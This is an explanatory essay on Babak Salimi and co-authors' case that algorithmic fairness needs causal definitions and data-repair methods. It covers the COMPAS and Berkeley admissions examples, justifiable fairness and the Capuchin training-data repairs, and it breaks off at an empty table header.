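# Babak Salimi's argument that algorithmic fairness is a causal and data-management problem

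## What does Salimi claim, and what must a reader know to follow it?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies software used to make or inform decisions about people, such as whom to admit, hire or lend to. Most such software learns from records of past decisions. If the people who made those decisions discriminated, the software can repeat the pattern. Researchers try to define unfair treatment of a group precisely enough to measure it, and then to build systems that avoid it.

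Babak Salimi, a data-management researcher at the University of California, San Diego, made a two-part argument about algorithmic fairness with Bill Howe, Dan Suciu and Luke Rodriguez when all four worked at the University of Washington. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019), an article in the IEEE Data Engineering Bulletin, contains both parts.

Part of the argument, which Salimi makes with two co-authors, is that "the concept of fairness requires causal reasoning". Suppose a university admits a larger share of male applicants than female applicants. Whether that is discrimination depends on what caused the gap, which can't be determined from the admission rates alone. Most popular fairness measures use only such rates, so on this view they can classify a fair process as unfair or an unfair one as fair.

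They also argue that algorithmic fairness is "fundamentally a data management problem", because bias can enter whenever people choose sources or clean and filter rows, before any model exists. They propose to treat fairness as an integrity constraint, the database term for a rule that stored data must obey, such as a rule that no two customers share an account number. People who handle the data would then have to preserve the constraint "from data gathering through the deployment of a machine learning model".

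A reader can accept Salimi's claim that fairness should be defined causally without accepting his claim that it should be enforced by editing data, and vice versa. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced their system, sorts earlier methods by whether they define fairness through correlations or causes, and by whether they change the learning algorithm or the data going in and out of it. Earlier methods covered three of the four combinations. Some paired a causal definition with a modified algorithm, and others modified data to satisfy a correlational definition. The new system covers the fourth combination by enforcing a causal definition in the data.

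### The people and the papers

Salimi came to fairness from database theory. He gives 2016 as the year of his doctorate, which he did at Carleton University in Ottawa under Leopoldo Bertossi. He worked there on causality in databases, where "cause" has a narrower sense than in the fairness papers. The causes of an answer to a database query are the stored rows responsible for it. In *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back*, Salimi and Bertossi (2014) showed how to get from such causes to database repairs and back. A repair is a small change that makes a database obey its constraints, and the fairness work uses repair with a new kind of constraint. In *Query-Answer Causality in Databases*, Salimi and Bertossi (2015) connected the problem of finding causes to other kinds of diagnosis. After Carleton, Salimi was a postdoctoral researcher with Suciu in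 the University of Washington's database group. He then moved to UC San Diego, where his faculty page, *Babak Salimi*, lists him as an assistant professor in the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute.

The causal half of the argument appeared first. In *Bias in OLAP Queries*, Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu (2018) presented HypDB, a system that rewrites a database query comparing group averages into one that estimates causal effects. They intended it for business analysts, but they also named unfair algorithms as an important application and wrote that any valid proof of unfairness requires evidence of causality.

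Capuchin, a system that inserts and deletes rows of training data to enforce a fairness constraint, followed in 2019. Salimi, Rodriguez, Howe and Suciu presented it that summer in Amsterdam at SIGMOD, a leading database conference, where it won the best paper award (Keller 2019, *Capuchin Wins Best Paper Award at ACM's SIGMOD Conference*). The conference version is titled *Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues 2019), and the extended version is titled *Capuchin*. The Bulletin article came next and widened the case from one system to data management in general. *Database Repair Meets Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu 2020), a further version for the wider database community, appeared in the journal SIGMOD Record in July 2020.

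"Salimi's argument" is shorthand for joint work. Howe and Suciu also make the general claims, Rodriguez co-developed the definitions and the repair method, and Johannes Gehrke, then at Microsoft, co-developed HypDB.

### Four measures that need only counting

The measures Salimi criticizes share a few symbols. $S$ is the protected attribute, a trait that should not improperly influence a decision, with $S=1$ for the protected group (women, in the admissions case) and $S=0$ for the privileged one. $Y$ is the training label, the recorded result a model learns from, which here is the admission committee's decision. $O$ is the outcome being judged, here the model's prediction. For both $Y$ and $O$, 1 means admission.

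*Demographic parity* requires the model to give both groups the positive outcome at the same rate:

$$\Pr(O=1 \mid S=1) = \Pr(O=1 \mid S=0)$$

*Conditional statistical parity* requires equal rates only among people who match on a set $A$ of admissible attributes. These are the variables through which the user accepts that the protected attribute may influence the outcome. If department is admissible, the measure compares women and men who applied to the same department. For every value $a$,

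$$\Pr(O=1 \mid S=1, A=a) = \Pr(O=1 \mid S=0, A=a)$$

*Equalized odds* brings in the label and requires the model to make both kinds of mistake equally often in both groups. Among applicants whom the committee rejected, the model must wrongly predict admission at the same rate for women and men (the false positive rate). Among those whom the committee admitted, it must wrongly predict rejection at the same rate (the false negative rate):

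$$\Pr(O=1 \mid S=1, Y=0) = \Pr(O=1 \mid S=0, Y=0)$$
$$\Pr(O=0 \mid S=1, Y=1) = \Pr(O=0 \mid S=0, Y=1)$$

*Predictive parity* swaps the roles of $Y$ and $O$. It requires a given prediction to be equally reliable for both groups, so that of the women and the men for whom the model predicts admission, the committee really admitted the same share:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid O=i, S=1) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid O=i, S=0), \quad i = 0, 1$$

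Other writers often ask for this only when $O=1$. Salimi and colleagues ask for it at both values. (Their sentence applying the measure to admissions starts from applicants who "actually got admitted", which describes an error rate and so belongs to equalized odds. The formula is the thing to go by.)

Equalized odds and predictive parity are easy to confuse, so here is an invented case.

| | Women | Men |
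|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Admitted by the committee | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, predicted admitted | 30 | 45 |
| Rejected by the committee | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, predicted admitted | 12 | 8 |

Equalized odds holds exactly, because the false positive rate is 20% for both women (12 of 60) and men (8 of 40), and the false negative rate is 25% for both (10 of 40 women and 15 of 60 men). Predictive parity fails. The model predicts admission for 42 women, of whom the committee admitted 30 (71%), and for 53 men, of whom it admitted 45 (85%). Demographic parity also fails, because the model predicts admission for 42% of women and 53% of men. Conditional statistical parity can't be judged without data on departments.

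Each of the four measures states that two variables are independent or conditionally independent. Two variables are *independent* when knowing one gives no information about the other. $X$ and $Y$ are *conditionally independent* given $Z$, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$, when they are independent among rows that share the same value of $Z$. Demographic parity is $S \perp O$, conditional statistical parity is $S \perp O \mid A$, equalized odds is $S \perp O \mid Y$, and predictive parity is $S \perp Y \mid O$. Anyone who has the table can estimate all four by counting rows, without knowing how the data were generated. The authors call the measures associational for this reason, and criticize them for it.

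### What a causal graph adds

A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows between them, in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable depends on its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and on outside chance, so the probability of a whole row is a product with one factor for each variable:

$$\Pr(\mathbf{V}) = \prod_{X \in \mathbf{V}} \Pr(X \mid \mathrm{Pa}(X))$$

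The strong assumptions in a causal diagram are in the arrows it leaves out. Omitting an arrow from gender to admission assumes that gender has no direct effect on admission. This assumption has consequences we can look for in data, because a missing arrow implies that the two variables are conditionally independent given a suitable set of others. Salimi and his coauthors use this implication to turn a causal definition of fairness into a property of a data table.

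A graph also lets us distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X=x)$ for an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$ from outside. We work out its effects by deleting every arrow into $X$, fixing $X$ at $x$, and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged.

Salimi and colleagues explain the operator with a coin. Flip it and record the result as $Z$, either 0 or 1. Copy $Z$ into $X$, then copy $X$ into $Y$. The graph is $Z \to X \to Y$. Now force $X$ to be 0. The arrow from $Z$ disappears, so its factor $\Pr(X \mid Z)$ drops out of the product:

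$$\Pr(Y=y, Z=z \mid do(X=0)) = \Pr(Z=z)\,\Pr(Y=y \mid X=0)$$

$Z$ is still a fair coin, but $Y$ is a copy of $X$ and so is certain to be 0.

If the arrows are reversed, we flip the coin for $Y$, copy $Y$ into $X$, and copy $X$ into $Z$. Forcing $X$ to be 0 now has no effect on $Y$, because $Y$ got its value before we intervened on $X$. $Y$ is still 0 with probability one half.

Someone who saw only the recorded data could not tell the two set-ups apart, however many rows they collected, because both produce rows that read 0, 0, 0 half the time and 1, 1, 1 the other half. Yet changing $X$ always changes $Y$ in one set-up and never does in the other. If fairness depends on how gender affects admissions, then no formula that uses only observed frequencies can define it in general. This is the best short argument for the causal half of the claim, but a causal definition requires the user to know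 something about the arrows.

Intervening on a variable with no parents gives the same outcome probabilities as conditioning on its observed value. Gender has no parents in the authors' admissions graphs, so intervening on gender alone gives the same number as looking up the admission rate for each gender. The operator matters when one also fixes a later variable, such as department, which gender and much else may affect. The authors' own definition, justifiable fairness, fixes variables in this way. It requires that changing the protected attribute make no difference to the outcome whenever at least all the admissible attributes are held fixed by intervention.

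Holding a variable fixed by intervention is safer than selecting the rows where it has a particular value, because selecting on a common effect of two variables can make them correlated even when they are otherwise unrelated. For example, if you toss two fair coins many times and keep only the tosses with at least one head, the second coin is always heads when the first is tails, but only half the time when the first is heads. The coins don't influence each other, and they are correlated only because you discarded the tosses with two tails.

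The same thing can happen with job applicants. Suppose skill is equally distributed among men and women, and an employer interviews the highly skilled applicants but also some less skilled men. The women interviewed are then more skilled on average than the men, so an analyst who looks only at the interviewees will find a link between gender and skill that does not exist among all applicants. Department can also be a common effect, if both gender and qualifications influence where people apply. Comparing applicants within the same department, as conditional statistical parity can require, can then create a similarly misleading link between gender and qualifications.

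Filtering, the removal of rows that fail some condition, connects the causal and data-management parts of Salimi's argument. It is perhaps the most common step in preparing training data, and Salimi and colleagues point out that it can introduce bias even when the raw data has none. A model trained afterwards learns only from the remaining rows.

### Where to intervene

There are three places to correct an unfair system. *Pre-processing* changes the training data, *in-processing* changes the learning algorithm, and *post-processing* changes the predictions after the model has made them.

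A cruder fix is to delete the protected attribute and train on what remains. Salimi and colleagues open the Capuchin paper with Amazon's attempt, as Reuters reported it. In 2014 an Amazon team began building software to score job applicants from one to five, which it trained on ten years of recruiting data. By 2015 the team had found that the software favored men. Amazon edited it to ignore gender but couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate in some other way, and abandoned the project in 2017. The remaining columns can still reveal a deleted attribute. Keywords in a résumé can indicate gender, and a zip code tends to predict race because of segregation.

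The authors prefer pre-processing mainly because a corrected dataset works with any learning algorithm, whereas engineers who build fairness into an algorithm have to do it again for every application. They also consider data release, because an organization that publishes a dataset can't control what others train on it, and discrimination in the data can spread to uses that nobody planned.

The first of these reasons counts only against in-processing. Post-processing also works with any algorithm, and the authors' classification of the field puts it in the same row as pre-processing. Their case for changing data rather than predictions must therefore rest on releasing and reusing the data, which matters a good deal to a statistics office but much less to a bank that trains one model for itself.

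The pipeline claim also covers more than the group had built tools for. At the time of the 2019 Bulletin article, Salimi and colleagues had working systems for detecting discrimination with queries (HypDB) and repairing training data (Capuchin). They proposed further research on filters that preserve fairness constraints, ways to spot biased sources of training labels, and records of data origin that would help explain where a bias came from.

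## Why do the authors say that statistical fairness metrics mislead?

Much of the research on algorithmic fairness grew out of a dispute in which one side relied on equalized odds and the other on predictive parity. It concerned COMPAS, a commercial system from the company Northpointe that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica collected records on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whom the police had arrested again by the end of March 2016. A false positive here is someone whom COMPAS rated high-risk but who had no new arrest. A false negative is someone with a new arrest whom it had rated low-risk. Salimi and colleagues give these rates:

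| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

COMPAS therefore violated equalized odds, and both gaps favored white defendants. Northpointe replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity, because defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend regardless of race.

### Why both sides could be right

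Take one group of defendants. Let $p$ be the share who reoffend, $h$ the share rated high-risk, and $PPV$ (positive predictive value) the share of those rated high-risk who reoffend. $FP$ and $FN$ are the two error rates. We can count the people who are rated high-risk but don't reoffend in two ways, and do the same for those who are rated high-risk and do reoffend:

$$FP\,(1-p) = (1-PPV)\,h \qquad\qquad (1-FN)\,p = PPV\,h$$

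Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

$$\frac{FP}{1-FN} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

Equalized odds makes the left side the same for both groups, and predictive parity does the same for the last factor. If both hold, $p/(1-p)$ must also be the same, so the groups must reoffend at equal rates. When they don't, no score can satisfy both metrics, which is the impossibility result Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017. In the COMPAS figures, the left side is 0.62 for Black defendants and 0.45 for white defendants. If predictive parity held exactly, the odds of a new arrest would have been about 1.4 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

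A perfect predictor is the one exception, because it has $FP=0$ and $PPV=1$, which makes both sides of the equation zero whatever the value of $p$. In the extended Capuchin paper, Salimi and colleagues give a second proof and state the result for any probability distribution, which is slightly too strong because of this exception. Their Bulletin article restricts the result to distributions in which every combination of values has a nonzero probability, and the proof works for those. Equalized odds ($S \perp O \mid Y$) and predictive parity ($S \perp Y \mid O$) together give $\Pr(S \mid Y=y) = \Pr(S \mid O=o)$ for every pair of values, so neither side can vary and $S$ is independent of $Y$.

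The authors also interpret the conflict between these metrics causally. On a causal graph, equalized odds corresponds to the protected attribute affecting the prediction only through the training label, while predictive parity corresponds to it affecting the label only through the prediction. This helps explain why the metrics conflict, but it doesn't show that either is wrong about COMPAS. To show that, the authors need cases where we already know whether a process is fair and a metric gives the wrong result.

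### Berkeley in 1973

Their real-world example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants for fall 1973. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* lists 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell analyzed the figures in the journal *Science* in 1975. Few departments showed a statistically significant gap, and about as many favored women as favored men. When they pooled the data in a way that accounted for departments making separate decisions, they found a small but significant bias in favor of women.

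The story that someone sued Berkeley over the gap, which Salimi and colleagues repeat, seems to be a legend. A search for the court's opinion found no such case, and writers appear to have copied the story from one another for decades. The admissions figures are real, and the argument doesn't depend on the lawsuit.

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the numbers for the six largest departments:

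| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

More than half of these men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with only 7% of the women. Freedman and colleagues adjust for this difference by averaging the departmental admission rates for each sex, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. The weighted averages are 39% for men and 43% for women. Such a reversal between a total and its parts is called Simpson's paradox.

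Berkeley's admissions data clearly fail demographic parity, but they roughly satisfy conditional statistical parity if department is an admissible attribute. The case therefore counts against demographic parity, but conditional statistical parity, which is also an associational metric, works quite well here.

### Two invented colleges

To challenge conditional statistical parity too, the authors invent two colleges, each with two departments. Department is the only attribute they label admissible.

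| | Department A | Department B | Whole college |
|---|---|---|---|
| College I, men | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| College I, women | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| College II, men | 10 of 10 (100%) | 40 of 90 (44%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| College II, women | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

College I admits people based on their hobbies, which in this example match gender exactly. Department A prefers the men's hobby and department B prefers the women's. Both departments discriminate, but their biases cancel out across the college. College I therefore passes demographic parity, although it fails conditional statistical parity.

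College II admits every qualified applicant and nobody else. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified, but they apply in different patterns. Forty of the 50 qualified women choose department A, along with 10 unqualified women. Only 10 men apply there, all of them qualified. Women therefore have a lower admission rate than men in both departments, and conditional statistical parity fails although nobody has discriminated. (The authors' text gives department A's two rates as 0.8 and 0.2. According to their table they are 0.8 for women and 1.0 for men. Parity fails either way.)

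A defender of conditional statistical parity could answer College II by adding qualifications to the admissible attributes. Equally qualified men and women in the same department then have identical admission rates, and the college passes. But this requires knowing that qualifications drive the decisions and having a record of them. If the departments instead ignored qualifications and admitted students by a lottery that gave men better odds than women, the table for College II could be exactly the same, but the gap would be discrimination. Any metric that uses only gender, department and admission gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

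### The authors' definition

Salimi and colleagues build their alternative from interventions. Let $\mathbf{V}$ be the set of all variables, and let $\mathbf{K}$ be any subset of them that excludes $S$ and $O$. An algorithm is *$\mathbf{K}$-fair* if, for every outcome $o$ and every setting $\mathbf{k}$ of those variables,

$$\Pr(O=o \mid do(S=0), do(\mathbf{K}=\mathbf{k})) = \Pr(O=o \mid do(S=1), do(\mathbf{K}=\mathbf{k}))$$

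An algorithm is *interventionally fair* if it is $\mathbf{K}$-fair for every possible $\mathbf{K}$, including the empty set. This is usually too strict. Berkeley's admissions would fail, because gender affected admission through the choice of department. The authors therefore let the user name a set $\mathbf{A}$ of admissible attributes. An algorithm is *justifiably fair* if it is $\mathbf{K}$-fair for every $\mathbf{K}$ that contains all of $\mathbf{A}$. With no admissible attributes, the two definitions are equivalent.

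They also prove a version that can be checked on a graph. If every directed path from $S$ to $O$ passes through an admissible attribute, the algorithm is justifiably fair. The converse holds if the distribution is *faithful* to the graph, meaning that no independence in the data arises only because effects happen to cancel.

In College I there is a path from gender to hobby to admission that avoids department. If we assign everyone to department A, 80% of men and 20% of women get in, so the college isn't justifiably fair. In College II, gender reaches admission only through department. With $G$ for gender, $D$ for department and $Q$ for qualifications, assigning everyone of gender $g$ to department $d$ gives

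$$\Pr(O=1 \mid do(G=g), do(D=d)) = \sum_q \Pr(O=1 \mid g, d, q)\,\Pr(q \mid g) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for both genders and both departments, so College II is justifiably fair. The 80% that we see for women in department A reflects which women applied there.

The data alone are not enough for this calculation, because the sum for men in department A includes the admission rate of unqualified men, and none applied. We have to assume that the department would treat them as it treats unqualified women. That is reasonable if the graph is right, but we also wanted to find out whether the department treats men and women alike.

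The authors also claim that equalized odds and predictive parity are neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness. They are right that the metrics aren't sufficient, because a model that reproduced College I's decisions exactly would make no errors for either gender, so it would satisfy both metrics while repeating the discrimination.

To show that the metrics aren't necessary for fairness, Salimi and colleagues consider a model trained only on qualifications in a setting like College II, and write that it violates both predictive parity and equalized odds. With College II's own numbers it satisfies both, because qualifications predict admission perfectly there. The graph just doesn't guarantee that the metrics hold. A better example has departments that differ in strictness. Suppose that half of each gender is qualified, that 100 men apply to a department that admits every qualified applicant,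 and that 100 women apply to one that admits half of its qualified applicants. If a model predicts admission for everyone qualified, gender has no influence on its predictions, but it violates both metrics. It is right about all 50 of the men it selects but only 25 of the 50 women, so predictive parity fails. Among rejected applicants, it wrongly predicts admission for none of the 50 men and 25 of the 75 women, so equalized odds fails.

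### Why not an existing causal definition?

Other researchers had already defined fairness causally. In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness*, under which a decision is fair if the person would have received the same decision had their protected attribute been different. Salimi and colleagues mainly object that we can't learn this about individuals from data, since nobody observes the same applicant as both a man and a woman.

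The authors also give the example of a college that secretly flips a coin for each applicant, then admits men on heads and women on tails. Every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different, but half of each group gets in. The college satisfies counterfactual fairness because that definition averages over the unrecorded coin flips. The authors acknowledge that it also satisfies their own definition, interventional fairness. If the flips are recorded, the college fails both. The example therefore shows a limit of both definitions and gives no reason to prefer interventional fairness.

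*Proxy fairness*, which Niki Kilbertus and colleagues also proposed in 2017, requires that intervening on stand-ins for the protected attribute leave the outcome's distribution unchanged. Here the objection is stronger. In College I, hobby is a perfect stand-in for gender, and changing it leaves the overall admission rate at 32%. The college passes because nothing holds department fixed. The same happens if department A admits only qualified men, department B admits only qualified women, and applicants choose between them at random. (The authors put the resulting admission rate at one half for each gender. It should be one quarter, which doesn't affect the verdict.)

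*Path-specific fairness* forbids the protected attribute from influencing the outcome along chosen paths in the graph. The authors reject it because estimating the effect along a single path requires very strong assumptions. Their own definition, justifiable fairness, is closely related, since its graph version is also a rule about paths, but its users label variables rather than paths. This difference matters for affirmative action. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that wants to consider race directly while blocking the influence of culturally biased tests. Path-specific fairness can permit this, but justifiable fairness generally can't, because a direct arrow from race to admission has no variable on it to label admissible.

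### Who decides what is admissible?

Whether Berkeley's admissions are judged fair depends on how the user labels department, even though the data are the same. If department is labeled admissible, admissions are justifiably fair as long as gender affects them only through department. If it is labeled inadmissible, they are unfair.

Bickel and his co-authors thought the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and traced the gap to earlier stages of education. In their view, schooling and socialization steered women toward crowded graduate fields with less funding and worse job prospects. Someone might therefore accept department as admissible when judging the committees, but not when judging the whole route into graduate school.

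College II is just as sensitive. If unequal schooling made men more likely to be qualified, there would be a path from gender to qualifications to admission that doesn't pass through department. The college would then become unfair unless the user also labeled qualifications admissible.

The authors reply that "Only users can identify this classification", so they make it part of the problem's definition. I think this is the right reply, but it weakens their complaint that associational metrics depend on context and lack universality. Justifiable fairness also depends on context, though it gives users a place to write the moral judgment down. The COMPAS dispute, for instance, would become partly an argument about whether a defendant's prior record is admissible, given that policing helps to determine who has one.

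### Can gender be a separate cause?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that all these causal definitions assume *modularity*, which means that we can change one mechanism in a causal graph and leave the others as they are. To hold department fixed while switching an applicant's sex, we must treat the tendency to choose certain departments as separate from sex and caused by it.

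They argue that such tendencies are part of what sex is as a social category, and they compare sex to Catholicism. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what makes someone Catholic, so they don't seem to be effects of a separate trait of being Catholic. Likewise, part of being a woman in our society is that people steer you away from mathematics. If nobody had ever treated the sexes differently in such ways, preferring men might be like preferring people with detached earlobes, which is arbitrary but not sex discrimination as we know it. So they doubt that admissions in an imagined world where men and women choose the same departments can settle whether Berkeley discriminated in ours.

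One response is to define the intervention more narrowly, as a change in what the decision-maker perceives. Researchers have done this in experiments by changing the name on a job application. This definition can describe a direct effect of gender on a committee. It doesn't cover College I, where gender works through applicants' actual hobbies, though justifiable fairness is supposed to handle that case. The objection gives no reason to prefer associational metrics, since they also need a column for sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to keep formal models but add diagrams of what makes up a social category.

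### What causal fairness can cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues consider decision-makers who all want more graduates and who either value diversity or are indifferent to it. They prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies one of several causal definitions of fairness, there is another policy with the same number of places that all of these decision-makers would prefer.

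Their simulated example has 100,000 applicants, and the college sees only race and a test score. One group has had fewer educational opportunities and scores lower on average. Under counterfactual fairness, the best the college can do is hold a lottery in which everyone has the same chance. Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance across the scores they might have had as a member of the other group. If any score was possible, the applicant with the highest chance can meet this requirement only when all the chances are the same. Another policy would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class than the lottery would.

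The theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two definitions based on what would happen to people under each decision, but not justifiable fairness. It also assumes that the value of admitting different applicants varies continuously, whereas Salimi and colleagues assume variables with finitely many values, so we can't apply it directly to their definition. Admissible attributes should reduce the problem. If the test score is admissible, a college can admit by score instead of holding a lottery. But it still can't take race into account directly, which efficient policies in this setting often do. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem isn't limited to causal definitions.

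### Error rates answer a different complaint

The authors treat equalized odds as a failed attempt to detect discrimination. It can also measure who is harmed by a system's mistakes. Nilforoshan and colleagues distinguish the principle that an algorithm should perform comparably across groups from the principle that decisions should not depend on protected attributes.

Among defendants in Broward County who would not have been arrested again, COMPAS was almost twice as likely to rate a Black defendant high-risk as a white one. Black defendants may reasonably complain about this even if race influenced the score only through admissible attributes. Similarly, in the example of the two departments with different standards, the model ignores gender, but all of its false positives are women.

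Error rates are calculated as if the recorded label were true, a weakness that bears on the authors' case for looking at where data come from. ProPublica's label was a new arrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. A score could therefore have equal error rates across groups on that label and unequal ones on actual offending.

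## How can training data be changed to make a model fair?

The definition of justifiable fairness uses interventions on a causal graph, but someone training a model usually has only a table of past decisions. In the Capuchin paper, Salimi and colleagues use the definition to derive a condition that anyone can check by counting rows in the table. If the training data don't meet this condition, they change the data to satisfy it.

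### From a graph to a table

They start from the graph version of their definition (Theorem 3.5), which requires every directed path from $S$ to $O$ to pass through an admissible attribute. This is sufficient because holding the admissible attributes fixed deletes every arrow into them, which cuts every path from $S$ to $O$, so changing $S$ can no longer change $O$. The condition is also necessary if the distribution is faithful to the graph. If a path avoids the admissible attributes, holding fixed everything that isn't on it leaves only that path connecting $S$ to $O$, so changing $S$ changes the distribution of $O$.

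Without the causal graph, we can't trace paths, so Salimi and his coauthors use the *Markov boundary* of $O$. This is the smallest set of variables whose values, once known, leave the other variables with no further information about $O$. They prove, without assuming faithfulness, that an algorithm is justifiably fair if this set contains only admissible attributes.

The outcome $O$ doesn't exist until someone has trained a model, so the last step (Corollary 3.8) replaces it with the training label $Y$. With $\mathbf{I}$ for the inadmissible attributes, a model that learns the data well is justifiably fair if

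$$Y \perp S, \mathbf{I} \mid \mathbf{A}$$

For example, the training data can be changed so that, among applicants to the same department, gender and hobby give no information about who was admitted. A model trained on this data can't improve its predictions by using gender or hobby, so it depends only on department.

The corollary as printed has only $\mathbf{I}$ where the formula above has $S, \mathbf{I}$, and the paper's definition of inadmissible attributes leaves $S$ out. Taken literally, the corollary would permit a label that depends directly on gender. $S$ is required for the argument to hold, and the paper does include it in the experiments and in the lemma about test data.

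### What the guarantee assumes

The model has to be what the authors call a reasonable classifier, meaning that its predictions follow the rates in the training data:

$$\Pr(O=1 \mid \mathbf{X}=\mathbf{x}) \approx \Pr(Y=1 \mid \mathbf{X}=\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ is the set of columns the model uses. An assumption like this is unavoidable, because repairing the data can't constrain a model that ignores the data. Many classifiers violate the assumption as written, because they predict the more likely label for everyone in a group instead of reproducing the group's rate. The conclusion still holds for them, because if the estimated rate depends only on admissible attributes, so does the more likely label. The approximation sign is a bigger problem, because Salimi and colleagues give no bound on how much discrimination a small error in the learned rates can reintroduce.

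The guarantee also has to carry over to new people, whose data nobody has repaired. Lemma 5.1 covers them if the protected and inadmissible attributes are distributed, within each admissible group, as they are in the repaired data:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{test}}(s, \mathbf{i} \mid \mathbf{a}) = \Pr\nolimits_{\text{repaired}}(s, \mathbf{i} \mid \mathbf{a})$$

A model that had learned the right rate for every combination of attributes wouldn't need this. But a repair can delete every row with a certain combination, and the model must then guess when such a person applies. (The lemma is stated for the label $Y$ in the test data. Its proof concerns the model's predictions, which is the sensible reading, since repairing old records can't remove bias from new ones.)

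### Independence as a database constraint

Database researchers have long studied a rule that resembles conditional independence. Suppose a table lists courses, teachers and textbooks, and every teacher of a course uses all of its books. Then each teacher of a course must appear with each of its books. This is a *multivalued dependency*. A table $D$ with columns $\mathbf{X}$, $\mathbf{Y}$ and $\mathbf{Z}$ satisfies the dependency $\mathbf{Z} \twoheadrightarrow \mathbf{X}$ if we can split it into two smaller tables and join them again without gaining any rows:

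$$D = \Pi_{\mathbf{XZ}}(D) \bowtie \Pi_{\mathbf{ZY}}(D)$$

The multivalued dependency restricts only which combinations of values occur in the data, while independence also restricts how often they occur. Salimi and colleagues note in the conference version that the two are equivalent only when every distinct row is equally common. For example, Department A of College I, the invented college that admits people by hobby, has admitted some men and women and rejected others, so its data satisfy the dependency. But admission there is not independent of sex, since the department admits 80% of men and 20% of women.

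The method numbers the copies of each identical row so that every row is distinct, then repairs the numbered table. Any table that satisfies the dependency with the copy number included also satisfies the independence condition.

The numbered version requires more than independence. If copy numbers go with gender, every numbered man must appear once as admitted and once as rejected, so each department ends up with equal numbers of admissions and rejections, or with only one of the two. The extended paper includes a theorem that the method finds the smallest repair, but the paper's own example contradicts this. In admissions terms, the example has a group of three admitted men, two rejected men and two admitted women. The paper's repair deletes one admitted man and one admitted woman and inserts a rejected woman, which makes three changes. Deleting both women would take only two and would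 also satisfy independence, because only men would remain. In College I's department A, the smallest exact repair of the numbered table would delete all 32 admitted applicants, or all 20 men if copy numbers go with admission instead of gender. In their experiments, Salimi and his coauthors had the solver enforce the constraint only approximately.

### Three ways to repair a table

Salimi and colleagues state that finding a minimal repair is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. They infer this from the hardness of nonnegative matrix factorization, but that result doesn't cover the rank-one case they use, which is easy. The claim is still plausible if we measure a repair by the number of rows it changes. If a repair may only delete rows, fixing a multivalued dependency within one group means finding the largest complete block, a set of rows that pairs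 every chosen value of one attribute with every chosen value of the other. That problem is known to be NP-hard.

Their most flexible method translates the repair into *weighted MaxSAT*, the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible when some are compulsory. Each existing row, and each row that the join above would add, gets a true-or-false variable for whether it belongs in the repaired table. A minimal repair provably never needs any other rows. Compulsory conditions, called hard clauses, enforce the dependency. For instance, if the repaired table contains an admitted man and a rejected woman in one department, it must also contain an admitted woman in that department. The optional conditions, called soft clauses, are to keep each existing row and leave out each new one. They all have equal weight, so the best solution makes the fewest changes to the table. The user can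 also supply only a fraction of the hard clauses and get a partial repair.

*Matrix factorization* starts with a table of counts for each admissible group, with one row for each combination of protected and inadmissible attributes and one column for each label. The independence condition holds exactly when every row is a multiple of the same row, meaning the table has rank one. The method finds the nearest rank-one table without negative entries, measuring distance by the squared differences between counts.

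*Independent coupling* skips the search. It keeps the overall rate of each label within the admissible group and applies it to everyone there:

$$\Pr\nolimits'(y, s, \mathbf{i}, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{\Pr(y, \mathbf{a})\,\Pr(s, \mathbf{i}, \mathbf{a})}{\Pr(\mathbf{a})}$$

The paper doesn't repair either of its invented colleges, but the calculation is easy. College I's department A admitted 32 of its 100 applicants, so independent coupling gives men and women a rate of 32% each, or 6.4 admissions among the 20 men and 25.6 among the 80 women. Copying every applicant five times would make these whole numbers. The table compares this repair with the results of other ways of measuring the smallest change.

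| Department A | Men admitted | Men rejected | Women admitted | Women rejected | Admission rate | Men among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
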